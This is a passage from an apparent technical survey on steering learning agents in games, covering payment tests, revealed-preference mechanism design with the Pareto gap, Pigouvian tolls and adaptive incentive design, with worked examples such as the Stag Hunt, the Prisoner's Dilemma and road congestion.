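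Yorulmaz and Başar tested the algorithm on a Stag Hunt and on two-agent Kuhn poker. In the Stag Hunt, over 20 runs, the hunters obeyed after the first few updates, while the recommendations started close to uniform and took longer to concentrate on Stag. This result is weak evidence about learning payoffs, because until its first estimates are ready, the algorithm sets every gain from disobedience to zero and recommends what is best for the designer. In this game, that is for both to hunt stag, which is already an equilibrium. Poker is a more serious test, and over ten runs all three measures fell during the first 50,000 steering rounds after some initial instability. The guarantee applies to far longer runs. In a two-agent game, its formula requires more than a million learning rounds for the first payment test alone, which means over a hundred million rounds in total.

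### Why a player without money may fail

In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study a leader that plays the game and can influence the other agent, the follower, only through its own actions. The leader knows its own payoffs but not the follower's, and it wants to earn as much as it could by committing to the best fixed mixed strategy and letting the follower respond. The paper proves that no method achieves this against every no-regret follower, even if the leader knows that the game is one of only two possibilities.

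| Leader, follower | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff in game 1 | Follower's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, Right is always better for the follower, so the leader's best option is to play Down and earn 0.1. In game 2, the leader should play Up slightly more than half the time. The follower then prefers Left, and the leader averages almost 0.5.

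Now suppose that the follower always plays Right. A leader that does well in game 1 will settle on Down. In game 2 it sees the same behaviour, so it settles on Down there too and earns 0.1 instead of 0.5. The follower has no regret, because Right is the best reply to Down. To tell the games apart, the leader would have to play Up until the follower regretted playing Right, and it loses 0.1 in each of those rounds if the game is really game 1. For any leader that keeps these losses small, there is a follower whose regret vanishes slowly enough that it can keep playing Right throughout the test.

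It matters that the follower can choose that speed, because a leader who knew that regret stays below √T could tell these two games apart by playing Up for much longer than √T rounds but much less than T. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume such a limit from the start, so their designer has an advantage besides money. Money still helps, because payments can change the comparison between any two of an agent's actions, whereas a leader can change it only as far as its own actions allow, and only by giving up some of its own payoff.

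The leader lacks only information. Zhang and colleagues note that it could steer the follower in both games if it knew the payoffs. Knowing how the follower learns can also be enough. Suppose each player has two actions and the follower always shifts towards the better reply to the leader's last move. The direction of each shift then shows which reply is better, and the leader can use binary search to find the point where the better reply changes. If the follower uses mirror ascent, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, and the leader knows its step sizes and penalty function, the leader can work out the payoff differences from the size of the shifts.

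### Do agents keep their contexts apart?

The zero-sum method needs far fewer separate contexts than the payment tests of Yorulmaz and Başar. It needs none for a single agent. For several agents, it needs one signal per action plus one for measuring, or three per hunter in the Stag Hunt. The payment tests need a new label for every agent in every test, so learning the Stag Hunt payoffs to within 0.05 could take about 350 labels per hunter.

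An agent that ignores the labels can quickly mislead the designer. Suppose the agent that values A at 0.3 more than B uses multiplicative weights on its whole history, with a step size of 0.5. The first two pairs of tests correctly narrow the bracket to between 0.17 and 0.39. But by then the generous payments in earlier tests have given B a lead of 333. The next test pays 0.22 for B, which is too little, but the lead takes 4,300 of the test's 5,184 rounds to wear off. The agent therefore plays B more than 80% of the time, and the designer wrongly concludes that the difference is at most 0.24.

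Software can meet the assumption if it treats the label as part of the situation. An advertising program that starts from scratch for each new campaign does something similar. People are less likely to meet it, since a commuter who has spent a month in one toll trial will probably bring habits from it into the next. Some carry-over is harmless, because the proofs require only low regret under each label, and an agent can use what it already knows as long as it still adapts quickly. Yorulmaz and Başar describe weakening the assumption as an important direction for future work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues leave open whether payments without signals could be enough for several agents, and whether a designer could steer them without learning the whole game.

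A designer can check the assumption that agents keep their contexts apart by running the same test twice, once after a period of high payments and once after a period of low ones. If the results differ by more than the margin of error, the assumption is false.

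## Adjusting the rules until observed mixed play looks socially optimal

Payment tests reveal an agent's incentives, but some designers have no money to pay for them. A regulator, for example, may be able to change prices, fees or limits and watch how firms respond, without seeing what the firms gain. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) proposes a method for designers who observe agents' mixed strategies but never their payoffs. The designer adjusts the rules until the observed play looks as though it maximises social welfare. The method extends a test that economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases fit stable tastes.

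### Afriat's test for a single shopper

Suppose a shopper spends 9 a week on apples and bread.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 1 loaf | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 4 loaves | 6 |

In week 1 the shopper bought the first bundle but could have bought the second and had 3 left over, so the shopper must prefer the first. In week 2 the shopper bought the second bundle but could have bought the first, again with 3 left over, so the shopper must prefer the second. No stable tastes explain both purchases. Economists call this way of inferring tastes from purchases revealed preference.

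If the shopper swaps the two purchases, each bundle costs 6 in the week it is bought, and the other would have cost 9. A shopper with only 6 to spend couldn't have afforded the other bundle in either week, so the choices don't show which one the shopper prefers, and the contradiction disappears.

Afriat's theorem, which dates from 1967, covers any finite number of purchases. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, summarise it, the purchases fit the maximisation of a continuous, increasing utility function exactly when they contain no cycle of this kind. There is an equivalent test that a computer can run quickly. If $p_t$ lists the prices in week $t$ and $x_t$ the purchase, there must be numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that

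$$u_s - u_t \;\le\; \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for all weeks } s, t.$$

Let $u_t$ be the shopper's utility in week t and $\lambda_t$ the value of a little extra money that week. The purchases in the table require $u_2 - u_1 \le -3\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -3\lambda_2$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible. After the swap, both right-hand sides are positive, so $u_1 = u_2$ satisfies both inequalities.

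### Extending the test to several agents

In Snow and Krishnamurthy's model, each agent chooses amounts, such as its transmission power, and limits on those amounts replace the shopper's budget. The designer fixes a set of rules φ, then varies the limits T times and observes play under each. Agent $i$ satisfies limit $t$ if $g^i_t(x) \le 0$, with equality when it reaches the limit. For a cap of 5 units, $g$ could be x − 5.

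Let $g^i_t(\mu_s)$ be the average value of that function when agent $i$ plays the mixed strategy it used under limit $s$. The observed play passes the test if every agent has numbers $u^i_t$ and $\lambda^i_t > 0$ such that

$$u^i_s - u^i_t \;\le\; \lambda^i_t\, g^i_t(\mu_s) \quad \text{for all } s, t.$$

By the theorem, these inequalities have a solution exactly when each agent can be assigned a concave utility function such that the observed strategies maximise the sum of the utilities under every limit. Concave means roughly that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. The utility functions must also be continuous, and every point must have a better one nearby, which rules out agents who are indifferent between all outcomes.

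The theorem requires the designer to choose each agent's limits so that they are shifted copies of one another, such as caps of 5, 6 and 7 units.

### The Pareto gap and the search for better rules

When the inequalities have no solution, the designer needs to know how far the play is from passing. Snow and Krishnamurthy define the Pareto gap L(φ) as the smallest number $r \ge 0$ for which

$$u^i_s - u^i_t \;\le\; \lambda^i_t\,\big[g^i_t(\mu_s) + r\big]$$

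has a solution for all agents and all pairs of limits. For the shopper in the table, the gap is 3, because the two right-hand sides stop being negative only when r reaches 3. The gap is therefore in units of the limit, not of welfare. Snow and Krishnamurthy show that it matches an established measure of how much of a budget a consumer would have to be wasting for the choices to make sense.

When s equals t, the left-hand side is zero, so r must be at least $-g^i_t(\mu_t)$, the part of the limit that the agent leaves unused. If even one agent leaves 0.1 unused, the gap is at least 0.1.

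The designer reduces the gap by trial and error:

1. It starts with some rules φ and draws a random direction Δ, which raises or lowers every parameter by the same amount.
2. It forms two trial rules, φ + cΔ and φ − cΔ, where c is small.
3. It runs the game under each trial rule with all T limits and records how the agents play.
4. It computes the gap for each trial rule by linear programming.
5. It moves φ toward the trial rule with the smaller gap, by a distance that depends on the difference, and adds a little random noise.
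6. It repeats the procedure with smaller perturbations, steps and noise.

Each step requires 2T observed games, however many parameters the rules have. The noise helps the search escape local optima.

Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that this search converges in probability to the rules with the smallest gap as the number of steps and the number of moves observed per game grow without limit. They conclude that if the smallest gap is zero, the search finds socially optimal rules, and that if it is positive, no permitted rules are socially optimal. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so if the gap stalls above zero after a finite run, the designer cannot tell whether better rules exist.

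The proof assumes that each agent's payoff is concave and increasing in its own action, that payoffs and limits are smooth, and that the gap changes smoothly with the rules. Smooth payoffs do not guarantee the last condition, because play can jump from one equilibrium to another. In the earlier Stag Hunt, the hunters moved to Stag under a tax slightly above 0.05 but stayed at Hare under one slightly below it. The method also fits the rules to the equilibrium the agents happened to play, and Snow and Krishnamurthy do not try to control any others.

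Concavity also limits the kind of mixed play the method can handle. An agent with a strictly concave payoff does better with the average of two amounts than with a gamble between them, so it has no reason to mix at equilibrium. The mixing in chicken is different because a driver cannot choose anything between swerving and going straight. To apply the method to chicken, one has to treat the probability of an action as the amount.

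#### Working from a limited number of moves

A designer usually sees individual moves and has to estimate the mixed strategies behind them. Snow and Krishnamurthy bound the resulting error. For three agents playing under ten limits of size 1, about 470 observed moves per agent under each limit are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that the true gap is at most 0.1 above the average estimate.

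Snow and Krishnamurthy also offer a more cautious version that computes the largest gap for any mixed strategies within a chosen distance of the observed frequencies. If the true strategies lie within that distance, the true gap cannot exceed the computed one. They acknowledge that the designer cannot directly check this condition.

The computation solves the problem for a short list of cases, adds the case that violates the solution most, and repeats. For three agents, five limits and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in the theoretical guarantee gives about 10³³ repetitions, but simulations needed eight on average.

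### The river-pollution experiment

Snow and Krishnamurthy tested the search on a standard example in which three firms along a river produce goods and pollution. If the three firms produce $X$ in total, a firm that produces $x_i$ earns

$$x_i\,\big(d_1 - d_2\sqrt{X}\big) \;-\; \big(a_i x_i + b_i x_i^2\big).$$

The $d_2$ term is the externality, since each firm's output lowers the price the others receive. The $a_i$ and $b_i$ terms are the firm's own costs. A local authority cannot see profits, but it can enforce a pollution limit of 100 at each of two monitoring stations. It also controls $d_2$ and two cost parameters per firm, for a total of seven parameters, each between 0 and 1.

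For each of ten variations, the researchers drew new emission coefficients, which determine how much each firm's output counts towards the limits. They computed the Nash equilibria with existing software instead of simulating how firms might learn them. In all 200 runs from random starting rules, the gap reached zero in fewer than 30 steps. At 20 games per step, each run used fewer than 600 observed equilibria.

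The result shows that the search can work quickly with seven parameters. It is weaker evidence about welfare, because the researchers plotted the gap and not the firms' total profit. The authority could lower the gap in ways that have little to do with coordination. Setting $d_2$ to zero stops the firms from affecting one another's profits, leaving no externality in profits to correct. Cutting costs encourages firms to produce up to the pollution limit, and they must reach that limit for the gap to be zero if the formula applies to it as written. The social objective also counts only the three firms' profits, so harm to other users of the river matters only through the limit.

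The experiment also departs from the theorem's conditions, because the firms share each limit instead of having their own, and changing the emission coefficients tilts the limits rather than shifting them. In a second simulation, where firms share radio spectrum, welfare did rise as the gap fell.

### A zero gap with low welfare

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a zero gap can mislead. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent's action is the share of the time it defects, and the designer caps that share at 0.5 in one game and 0.8 in another.

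An agent that defects with share x against one that defects with share y earns

$$3 + 2x - 3y - xy$$

on average. This always rises with x, so both agents defect as often as the cap allows. Their play passes the test. Setting each $u_t$ equal to the cap and each $\lambda_t$ to 1 solves all the inequalities, so the gap is zero. Yet welfare is 4.5 under the lower cap and 3.12 under the higher one, compared with 6 if both always cooperated.

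Full cooperation would fail the test because the agents would leave the whole cap unused, making the gap 0.8. A tax above 2 on defecting would lead both agents to cooperate, but this would raise the gap from 0 to 0.8, so the search would move away from the tax. Such a tax also violates the assumption that an agent's payoff rises with its own action, so the assumption excludes the rules this designer needs.

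The problem is not specific to this game. The shopper's choices contradicted each other because the price change put each bundle well inside the budget from which the other was chosen. Shifted copies of a single limit never cross, so one always lies inside the other, and this contradiction cannot occur between agents who use up their limits. Under the theorem's conditions, the gap is therefore zero exactly when every agent always uses up its limit.

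Snow and Krishnamurthy's proof of the theorem relies on the group's best choice also using up every limit. This holds if total utility rises with every agent's action. It can fail if an action harms others more than it benefits the agent, as with pollution, congestion or defection.

The other half of the proof constructs the utilities that would make the observed play optimal:

$$U^i(x_i) = \min_s\big[u^i_s + \lambda^i_s\, g^i_s(x_i)\big].$$

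Each of these utilities depends only on the agent's own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the values above, the formula reduces to $U^i(x_i) = x_i$. These imaginary agents gain from defecting and lose nothing when others defect against them. Without externalities, selfish play is best for the group, so the existence of such utilities does not show whether the real agents' actions have externalities.

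*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents a version of Afriat's theorem that tests for Nash play in games where a single function captures all the agents' incentives. Its inequalities use one utility number per observation for the whole group instead of one for each agent. With ordinary budgets, adding up the solutions of Snow and Krishnamurthy's inequalities over the agents gives a solution to this theorem's inequalities. Any play that passes as socially optimal therefore also passes as selfish equilibrium play, which confirms that passing Snow and Krishnamurthy's test does not distinguish cooperation from selfishness.

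### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

Even a better test of the same data would have a more basic limit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer could subtract 5 from each agent's payoff whenever the other agent cooperates.

| Joint action | Original payoffs | Original welfare | Altered payoffs | Altered welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | −2, −2 | −4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
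| Only the second cooperates | 5, 0 | 5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |

Defecting still earns an agent 2 more than cooperating if the other agent cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. Agents that respond only to these differences behave identically in both games. But mutual defection gives the lowest welfare in the original game and the highest in the altered one, so a designer who sees only behaviour cannot know whether to prevent defection.

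*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves a general version of this. It splits each agent's payoff into a part that affects incentives and a part that depends only on what the other agents do. In any game with a pure equilibrium, the second part can be changed so that every pure equilibrium gives each agent zero, and every other outcome gives no agent more than zero and at least one agent less. This makes the pure equilibria maximise welfare without changing anyone's incentives.

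The payment tests of Zhang, Chen and colleagues and of Yorulmaz and Başar leave the same ambiguity about players' payoffs, so more data on behaviour does not remove it. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) therefore estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit observed equilibrium play instead of choosing one. That set always includes zero payoffs for everyone, which would make every outcome equally good.

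### Outside information that would help

The designer could determine the missing part of the payoffs if each agent had an action whose payoff did not depend on the others. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also stay out and earn 0 whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 more than staying out and defecting is worth 5 more. If the other defects, the differences are 0 and 1. A designer who learned these differences through payments would know the original payoffs. The designer could then rule out the altered game, in which staying out would earn −5 rather than 0 whenever the other agent cooperated.

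Snow and Krishnamurthy discuss such an action for a different reason, to ensure that agents are willing to take part. Their inequalities do not use its payoff, so it does not correct the gap. For example, suppose two fishing boats each earn their own catch × (10 − total catch), and the designer caps each boat's catch at either 2.8 or 3. A boat that stays in port earns zero whatever the other does. At sea, both boats catch as much as the cap allows, and the gap is zero under either cap. With the cap at 3, each earns 12, although each would earn 12.5 if they both caught 2.5.

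The designer doesn't need to know the payoff from staying out, as long as it is constant, because an unknown constant shifts welfare equally in every outcome and leaves their ranking unchanged. The constant's value does matter if the designer has to decide whether the whole activity is worthwhile. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026) notes that when agents discount the future by a factor β per round, a constant c in each round's payoff changes lifetime welfare by c/(1 − β). With β = 0.99, a constant of 0.1 per round changes lifetime welfare by 10.

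In some settings, the designer can measure the externality directly. Road sensors record how much each additional car slows the others, and water samples show how much pollution reaches people downstream. The designer must still decide how to value an hour of delay or a polluted river, but does not have to infer the harm from drivers' or firms' choices.

### One-shot games and repeated play

Snow and Krishnamurthy explicitly model a series of independent one-shot games, not a repeated game. The agents reach an equilibrium in each game and carry nothing over to the next. One reason for this choice is that repeated play can support good outcomes through reputation, which would make it harder to tell what the rules achieved.

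Agents who learn over many rounds fit the model only if their play settles before the designer records it. If this took thirty rounds per game, about as long as the hunters needed to settle on Hare, the 600 games in the pollution experiment would require 18,000 rounds, or 49 years for commuters who choose once a day. Habits from earlier rules can also distort what the designer sees, as they did in the payment tests.

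Agents who anticipate rule changes cause a different problem, because the convergence proof requires the same rules to produce the same play at every stage, whatever happened before. In the capped Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects 0.1 less than the cap allows loses at most 0.2 in that game but raises the gap from zero to at least 0.1. If it does this only under the higher of two trial taxes, the designer finds a smaller gap under the lower tax and moves toward it. The agent bears the loss only during the trials but benefits from the lower tax in every later round.

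This behaviour would gain the agent nothing in a single game, but in repeated play each move can also influence the next set of rules, and the incentive to do this grows with the number of rounds left. Snow and Krishnamurthy leave such agents to future work, because with them the gap would depend on the whole history of play and the convergence proof would no longer apply.

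## Tolls and taxes that adapt as agents learn

A designer that can measure externalities directly, for example with road sensors, can charge each agent for the full harm it causes others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

### A toll on the narrow road

Suppose many drivers choose between a narrow road, which takes x hours when a share x of them use it, and a highway, which always takes one hour. The narrow road is faster as long as anyone is on the highway, so selfish learners switch to it until everyone uses it and travels for an hour.

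The average travel time is x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest when the drivers split evenly. Half of them then travel for half an hour and the others for an hour, so the average is 0.75 hours.

One more driver on the narrow road slows down everyone already there. In general, if a share w of drivers use a road with travel time l(w), the externality of one more driver is

$$w\,l'(w),$$

the number of drivers delayed times the delay to each. On the narrow road this is simply x, or 0.5 at the even split. With a toll worth half an hour, the narrow road costs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the highway, and nobody gains by switching.

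The right toll equals the externality at the optimum. If the designer instead charged the externality at the start, when everyone is on the narrow road, the toll would be 1. Everyone would then leave the narrow road, and the average travel time would still be an hour.

A designer that doesn't know the optimum can approach it gradually, by moving the toll part of the way toward the externality it currently observes:

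$$p_{k+1} = (1-\beta)\,p_k + \beta\,e(x_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is the toll, $e(x_k)$ is the observed externality and β is the step size. In the table, β is 0.25 and drivers reach the new equilibrium, x = 1 − p, after each toll change.

| Update | Toll | Share on the narrow road, and externality | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.766 |
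| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 0.754 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Each update halves the distance to the right toll. With β = 1, the toll would jump between 0 and 1 forever, and the average travel time would never improve.

### From Sandholm's price schemes to adaptive incentives

Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, studied a road planner who does not know how many people want to drive or how much they mind delays. The planner could in principle ask drivers and assign them routes, but it cannot watch each driver, and one told to take a roundabout route may take a shorter one instead. The planner also cannot make the right route each driver's best choice whatever the others do, because if drivers are alike, a route that is always best for one is always best for all, and they would crowd onto it.

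Sandholm's solution adjusts the toll on each street to its current traffic, so that drivers always pay for the externality they are creating. On the narrow road the toll is x, so the total cost is 2x, compared with 1 on the highway. The difference, 2x − 1, is also the rate at which average travel time changes as drivers move onto the narrow road. Any switch that benefits a driver therefore reduces average travel time. Game theorists call this a potential game, because a single function, here average travel time, captures everyone's incentives. Drivers reach the optimum under any adjustment process in which routes with a lower total cost tend to gain users. Once traffic has settled, the planner can freeze the tolls at their current level.

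This argument requires total payoffs to be concave, which is typical of congestion but not of situations in which agents help one another. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005; published 2007) drops this condition and relies on noise in the agents' choices instead. One agent at a time revises its action using the logit formula introduced earlier, with η as the amount of noise. Each agent pays for the harm it currently does to the others, or receives a subsidy for the benefit. As the noise shrinks, the agents spend almost all their time at the best outcome.

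In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who joins a partner already hunting stag receives a subsidy of 1, and one who hunts stag alone receives no subsidy. With η = 0.1, the subsidy moves the long-run outcome from all-Hare 99% of the time to all-Stag 99% of the time.

However, all-Hare remains a strict equilibrium, so hunters leave it only by mistake. Hunters who start there take about 3,600 revisions on average to reach all-Stag, or about 6.5 million with η = 0.05. The designer also has to keep paying each hunter 1 per round. The earlier promise to compensate lone stag hunters achieves the same outcome much faster and costs nothing once both hunt stag.

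Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, took up externality pricing in a form that allows the charge to lag behind behaviour. They developed it further in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024). They argue that frequent changes to incentives often discourage participation. In their model, agent $i$ chooses an amount $x_i$, such as its electricity use, and minimises its own cost $\ell_i(x)$ plus a charge $p_i x_i$. The designer wants to minimise a social cost Φ(x). Agent $i$'s externality is

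$$e_i(x) = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i},$$

the difference between what a little more of its action costs society and what it costs the agent. The designer updates each charge by the rule from the road example.

If the charges and the behaviour both stop changing, each $p_i$ must equal $e_i$. Each agent's own marginal cost plus its charge then equals the marginal cost to society. When Φ is strictly convex, only the social optimum meets this condition, so the process cannot settle anywhere else.

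The designer does not always need to know the agents' costs. To set road tolls, it needs to know the traffic on each road and how quickly delay there rises with traffic. For electricity, suppose each consumer's private cost depends only on its own use, and the social cost is the sum of these private costs plus the strain on the grid. The private costs then cancel in the formula, leaving only the strain. In other games, the designer needs to find out each agent's marginal cost at its current action.

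### Fast agents and a slow designer

Convergence is harder to prove than optimality at rest, because agents and charges keep changing in response to each other. Maheshwari and colleagues separate the two movements with a two-timescale update. In round k, the agents move a fraction $\gamma_k$ of the way toward their new strategies, and the designer moves a fraction $\beta_k$ of the way toward the observed externality. The fractions must satisfy

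$$\sum_k \gamma_k = \sum_k \beta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k (\gamma_k^2 + \beta_k^2) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\beta_k}{\gamma_k} \to 0.$$

The infinite sums ensure that the agents and the designer can each move as far as they need to, and the finite sum of squares makes random errors die out. The last condition makes the designer adjust more and more slowly relative to the agents. For example, with $\gamma_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k = k^{-0.9}$, the designer's fraction is about an eighth of the agents' after a thousand rounds and a sixtieth after a million.

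From the agents' point of view, the charges eventually barely move, so the agents settle as they would under fixed charges. The designer can then treat them as if they were always at the equilibrium x*(p). The whole system behaves like

$$\dot p = e(x^*(p)) - p.$$

In the road example this is $\dot p = 1 - 2p$, which leads to 0.5 from any toll between 0 and 1.

The proof works for any learning rule that meets the following conditions. Each set of charges must have a single equilibrium that varies smoothly with the charges, and the agents must reach it from any starting point if the charges stay fixed. Play and charges must also stay bounded, and the slow equation must lead to the right charges.

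Maheshwari and colleagues verify the conditions for two kinds of game. In the first, agents on a network have quadratic costs, and convergence is guaranteed from any starting point if the agents affect each other symmetrically and not too strongly. In the second, drivers choose routes through a road network, and convergence is guaranteed only if the tolls start close to the right ones, the steps are small, and every lowest-cost route at the optimum carries some traffic. The theorem gives no estimate of how many rounds convergence takes.

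### Hypergradients and flat regions

A more obvious approach is to move the charges in whatever direction lowers social cost fastest. That direction comes from the hypergradient, the derivative of social cost with respect to the charges, taking the agents' response into account:

$$\nabla_p\,\Phi(x^*(p)) = \big(Dx^*(p)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla\Phi(x^*(p)).$$

The factor $\nabla\Phi$ shows how social cost changes with behaviour, and $Dx^*(p)$ shows how equilibrium behaviour changes with the charges. In the road example, these are 2x − 1 and −1.

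The response term is hard to obtain. When agents' choices are not at their limits, it equals minus the inverse of the matrix of derivatives of the agents' marginal costs. To calculate it, the designer would need to know how quickly each agent's marginal cost changes with its own and everyone else's actions, which is usually private information. The designer could instead estimate the response by changing one charge at a time, but the agents would have to settle again after each change.

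Even a designer that knows the hypergradient can get stuck at inefficient tolls. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two identical roads, where the travel time on each road equals its share of the traffic. Equal tolls split the drivers evenly, for an average travel time of 0.5. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone takes the cheaper road and the average is 1. Reducing the difference slightly leaves everyone on that road, so the hypergradient is zero and the designer doesn't change the tolls.

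The externality rule moves the tolls out of this region. If the tolls are 2 and 0, all drivers use the second road, and the externality is 0 on the first road and 1 on the second. With β = 0.25, the tolls become 1.5 and 0.25, then about 1.13 and 0.44. The difference between the tolls is now below 1, so drivers begin to return to the first road.

### Steering by the social gradient alone

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, simply leave out the response term. Their designer raises the charge on any action that currently increases social cost and lowers it on any action that reduces social cost:

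$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \beta_k\,\nabla\Phi(x_k).$$

At equilibrium, social cost then changes at the rate $\nabla\Phi^{\top} Dx^*\,\nabla\Phi$. This rate is negative whenever higher charges reduce the actions they apply to, in the sense that the symmetric part of $Dx^*$ is negative definite. The designer does not need to know how strongly agents respond to the charges.

At any equilibrium where agents are not at their limits, this rule and the externality rule make the same change. An agent there has $\partial \ell_i/\partial x_i + p_i = 0$, so

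$$e_i(x) - p_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i} - \Big(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i} + p_i\Big) = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the road example, both rules produce the tolls in the table, but they differ before agents settle and in what the designer has to know. The social-gradient rule requires the derivative of social cost. If social cost includes the agents' private costs, as in the electricity example, that derivative depends on private information that cancels out in the externality formula. If the designer only wants total use to hit a published target, the social gradient is easy to compute, but the externality still contains private costs.

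Vasileiou and colleagues prove convergence under three main assumptions. The agents' marginal costs must be strongly monotone, which gives each set of charges a single equilibrium and makes the response to charges negative definite. Social cost must be strongly convex, with its optimum inside the agents' limits. The agents must also approach equilibrium under any fixed charges, with a common bound on their speed. In the two-timescale version, the designer must also know a safe region around the right charges and skip any update that would leave it.

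The method was tested on two small games. In the first, five agents on a network chose amounts between −2 and 2. From 100 random starts, the charges converged both when agents jumped to equilibrium and when they played best responses. In the second, two agents with coupled oscillating costs followed a gradient rule. A designer that was only slightly slower than the agents reacted to behaviour that had not settled and made larger errors, while with a much slower designer the charges took longer to reach their targets.

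In both games, social cost was half the squared distance from a chosen target, so the rule reduced to raising the charge on agents above the target and lowering it on those below. The tests show that this kind of feedback works in games with interacting agents, but they are weaker evidence that it can find an optimum the designer does not already know.

### Learning the agents' costs while steering

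A designer that knows its target can also estimate the agents' costs and calculate the right charges. Suppose a firm produces 4 units without a charge and 3 units with a charge of 1. If its marginal cost is linear, each increase of 1 in the charge cuts output by 1 unit, so a target of 2.5 units requires a charge of 1.5. Real observations are noisy, so the designer needs many of them. But if it always sets the charge it currently thinks is best, it keeps seeing the same response and learns little about how output changes with the charge.

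Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, therefore alternate between random probing charges and charges based on the best current estimate. They model each agent's marginal cost as a polynomial in everyone's actions with unknown coefficients. When an agent is not at one of its limits, its marginal cost must offset its charge, which gives the designer one equation per round. The designer uses least squares to estimate the coefficients from these equations. It probes whenever a measure of the information it has collected falls below a threshold that grows slightly faster than √t, where t is the number of rounds.

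The designer's regret is the sum over rounds of the squared difference between the social cost reached and the lowest possible. Over t rounds it grows no faster than √t log t, so the average unsquared difference shrinks at least about as fast as $t^{-1/4}$, the same rate as the payment rule for no-regret learners. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), an earlier version for agents whose costs do not depend on each other, defines regret as squared distance from the target, and the exponent on t in its best bound is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

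The designer observes the agents' actions exactly but has a noisy record of the charges, for example when a separate statistical agency does the estimating. If agents instead respond to a disturbed version of the charge, ordinary least squares is biased, so the designer issues each probing charge three times and compares the responses to remove the bias. The rates stay the same, but regret is now the loss relative to a designer that knows the agents' costs and faces the same disturbances.

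The number of unknowns limits how far this approach scales. With polynomials of degree three, the number of coefficients per agent grows from 56 with five agents to 1,771 with twenty. More importantly for learning agents, the model assumes that everyone reaches the new equilibrium in the same round as the charge.

#### Payments that cancel out over a season

Many actions have lasting effects, such as pollution that accumulates in a sea. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose actions change a shared state over a season of several steps. The state evolves linearly, and the agents have quadratic costs. At the start of each season, the designer announces payments that depend linearly on the state and on each agent's action. The agents then commit to an equilibrium plan for the whole season.

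If the designer knows the costs, it can choose taxes and subsidies that add up to exactly zero and make the socially optimal plan the only equilibrium. Many sets of payments do this, and they divide the burden differently among the agents. The adaptive algorithm is designed to find the smallest payments, measured by the sum of their squared coefficients, and these may not be the fairest.

When the costs are unknown, the designer estimates them from noisy records of states and actions, corrects for the bias caused by the noise, and adds small random changes to the payments. These changes shrink over the seasons but stay large enough to be informative. With n state variables and the best choice of shrinking rate, the average excess social cost falls like $H^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over H seasons, ignoring very slowly growing factors. The average budget imbalance falls like $H^{-1/(4n+2)}$. For two state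 variables, halving the bound on excess cost takes 32 times as many seasons, and halving the bound on the imbalance takes 1,024 times as many.

In simulations, three countries polluted two bodies of water over seasons of 15 steps. Average excess cost and average imbalance both approached zero. A comparison method that estimated costs without random changes stopped improving at a much larger error, which supports the case for deliberate probing. The noise had a variance of only 0.00001, and the countries followed the assumed model exactly.

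Designers can also balance the budget by asking agents for information. In Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2018), *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees*, agents who share a resource send messages about demand to their neighbours, and the messages determine allocations and taxes. The only equilibrium is efficient, and taxes sum to zero there but need not do so elsewhere. The rules also make best responses draw closer together, so a class of learners converges, including those who respond to the average of past play.

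### When agents adapt more slowly than the designer

Suppose the drivers in the road example close only 5% of the gap to their new equilibrium each round, while the designer keeps a step of 0.25. Under the externality rule, the toll rises to about 0.81 before falling back to 0.5. It overshoots because the narrow road is still crowded, but it can never exceed the highest externality observed.

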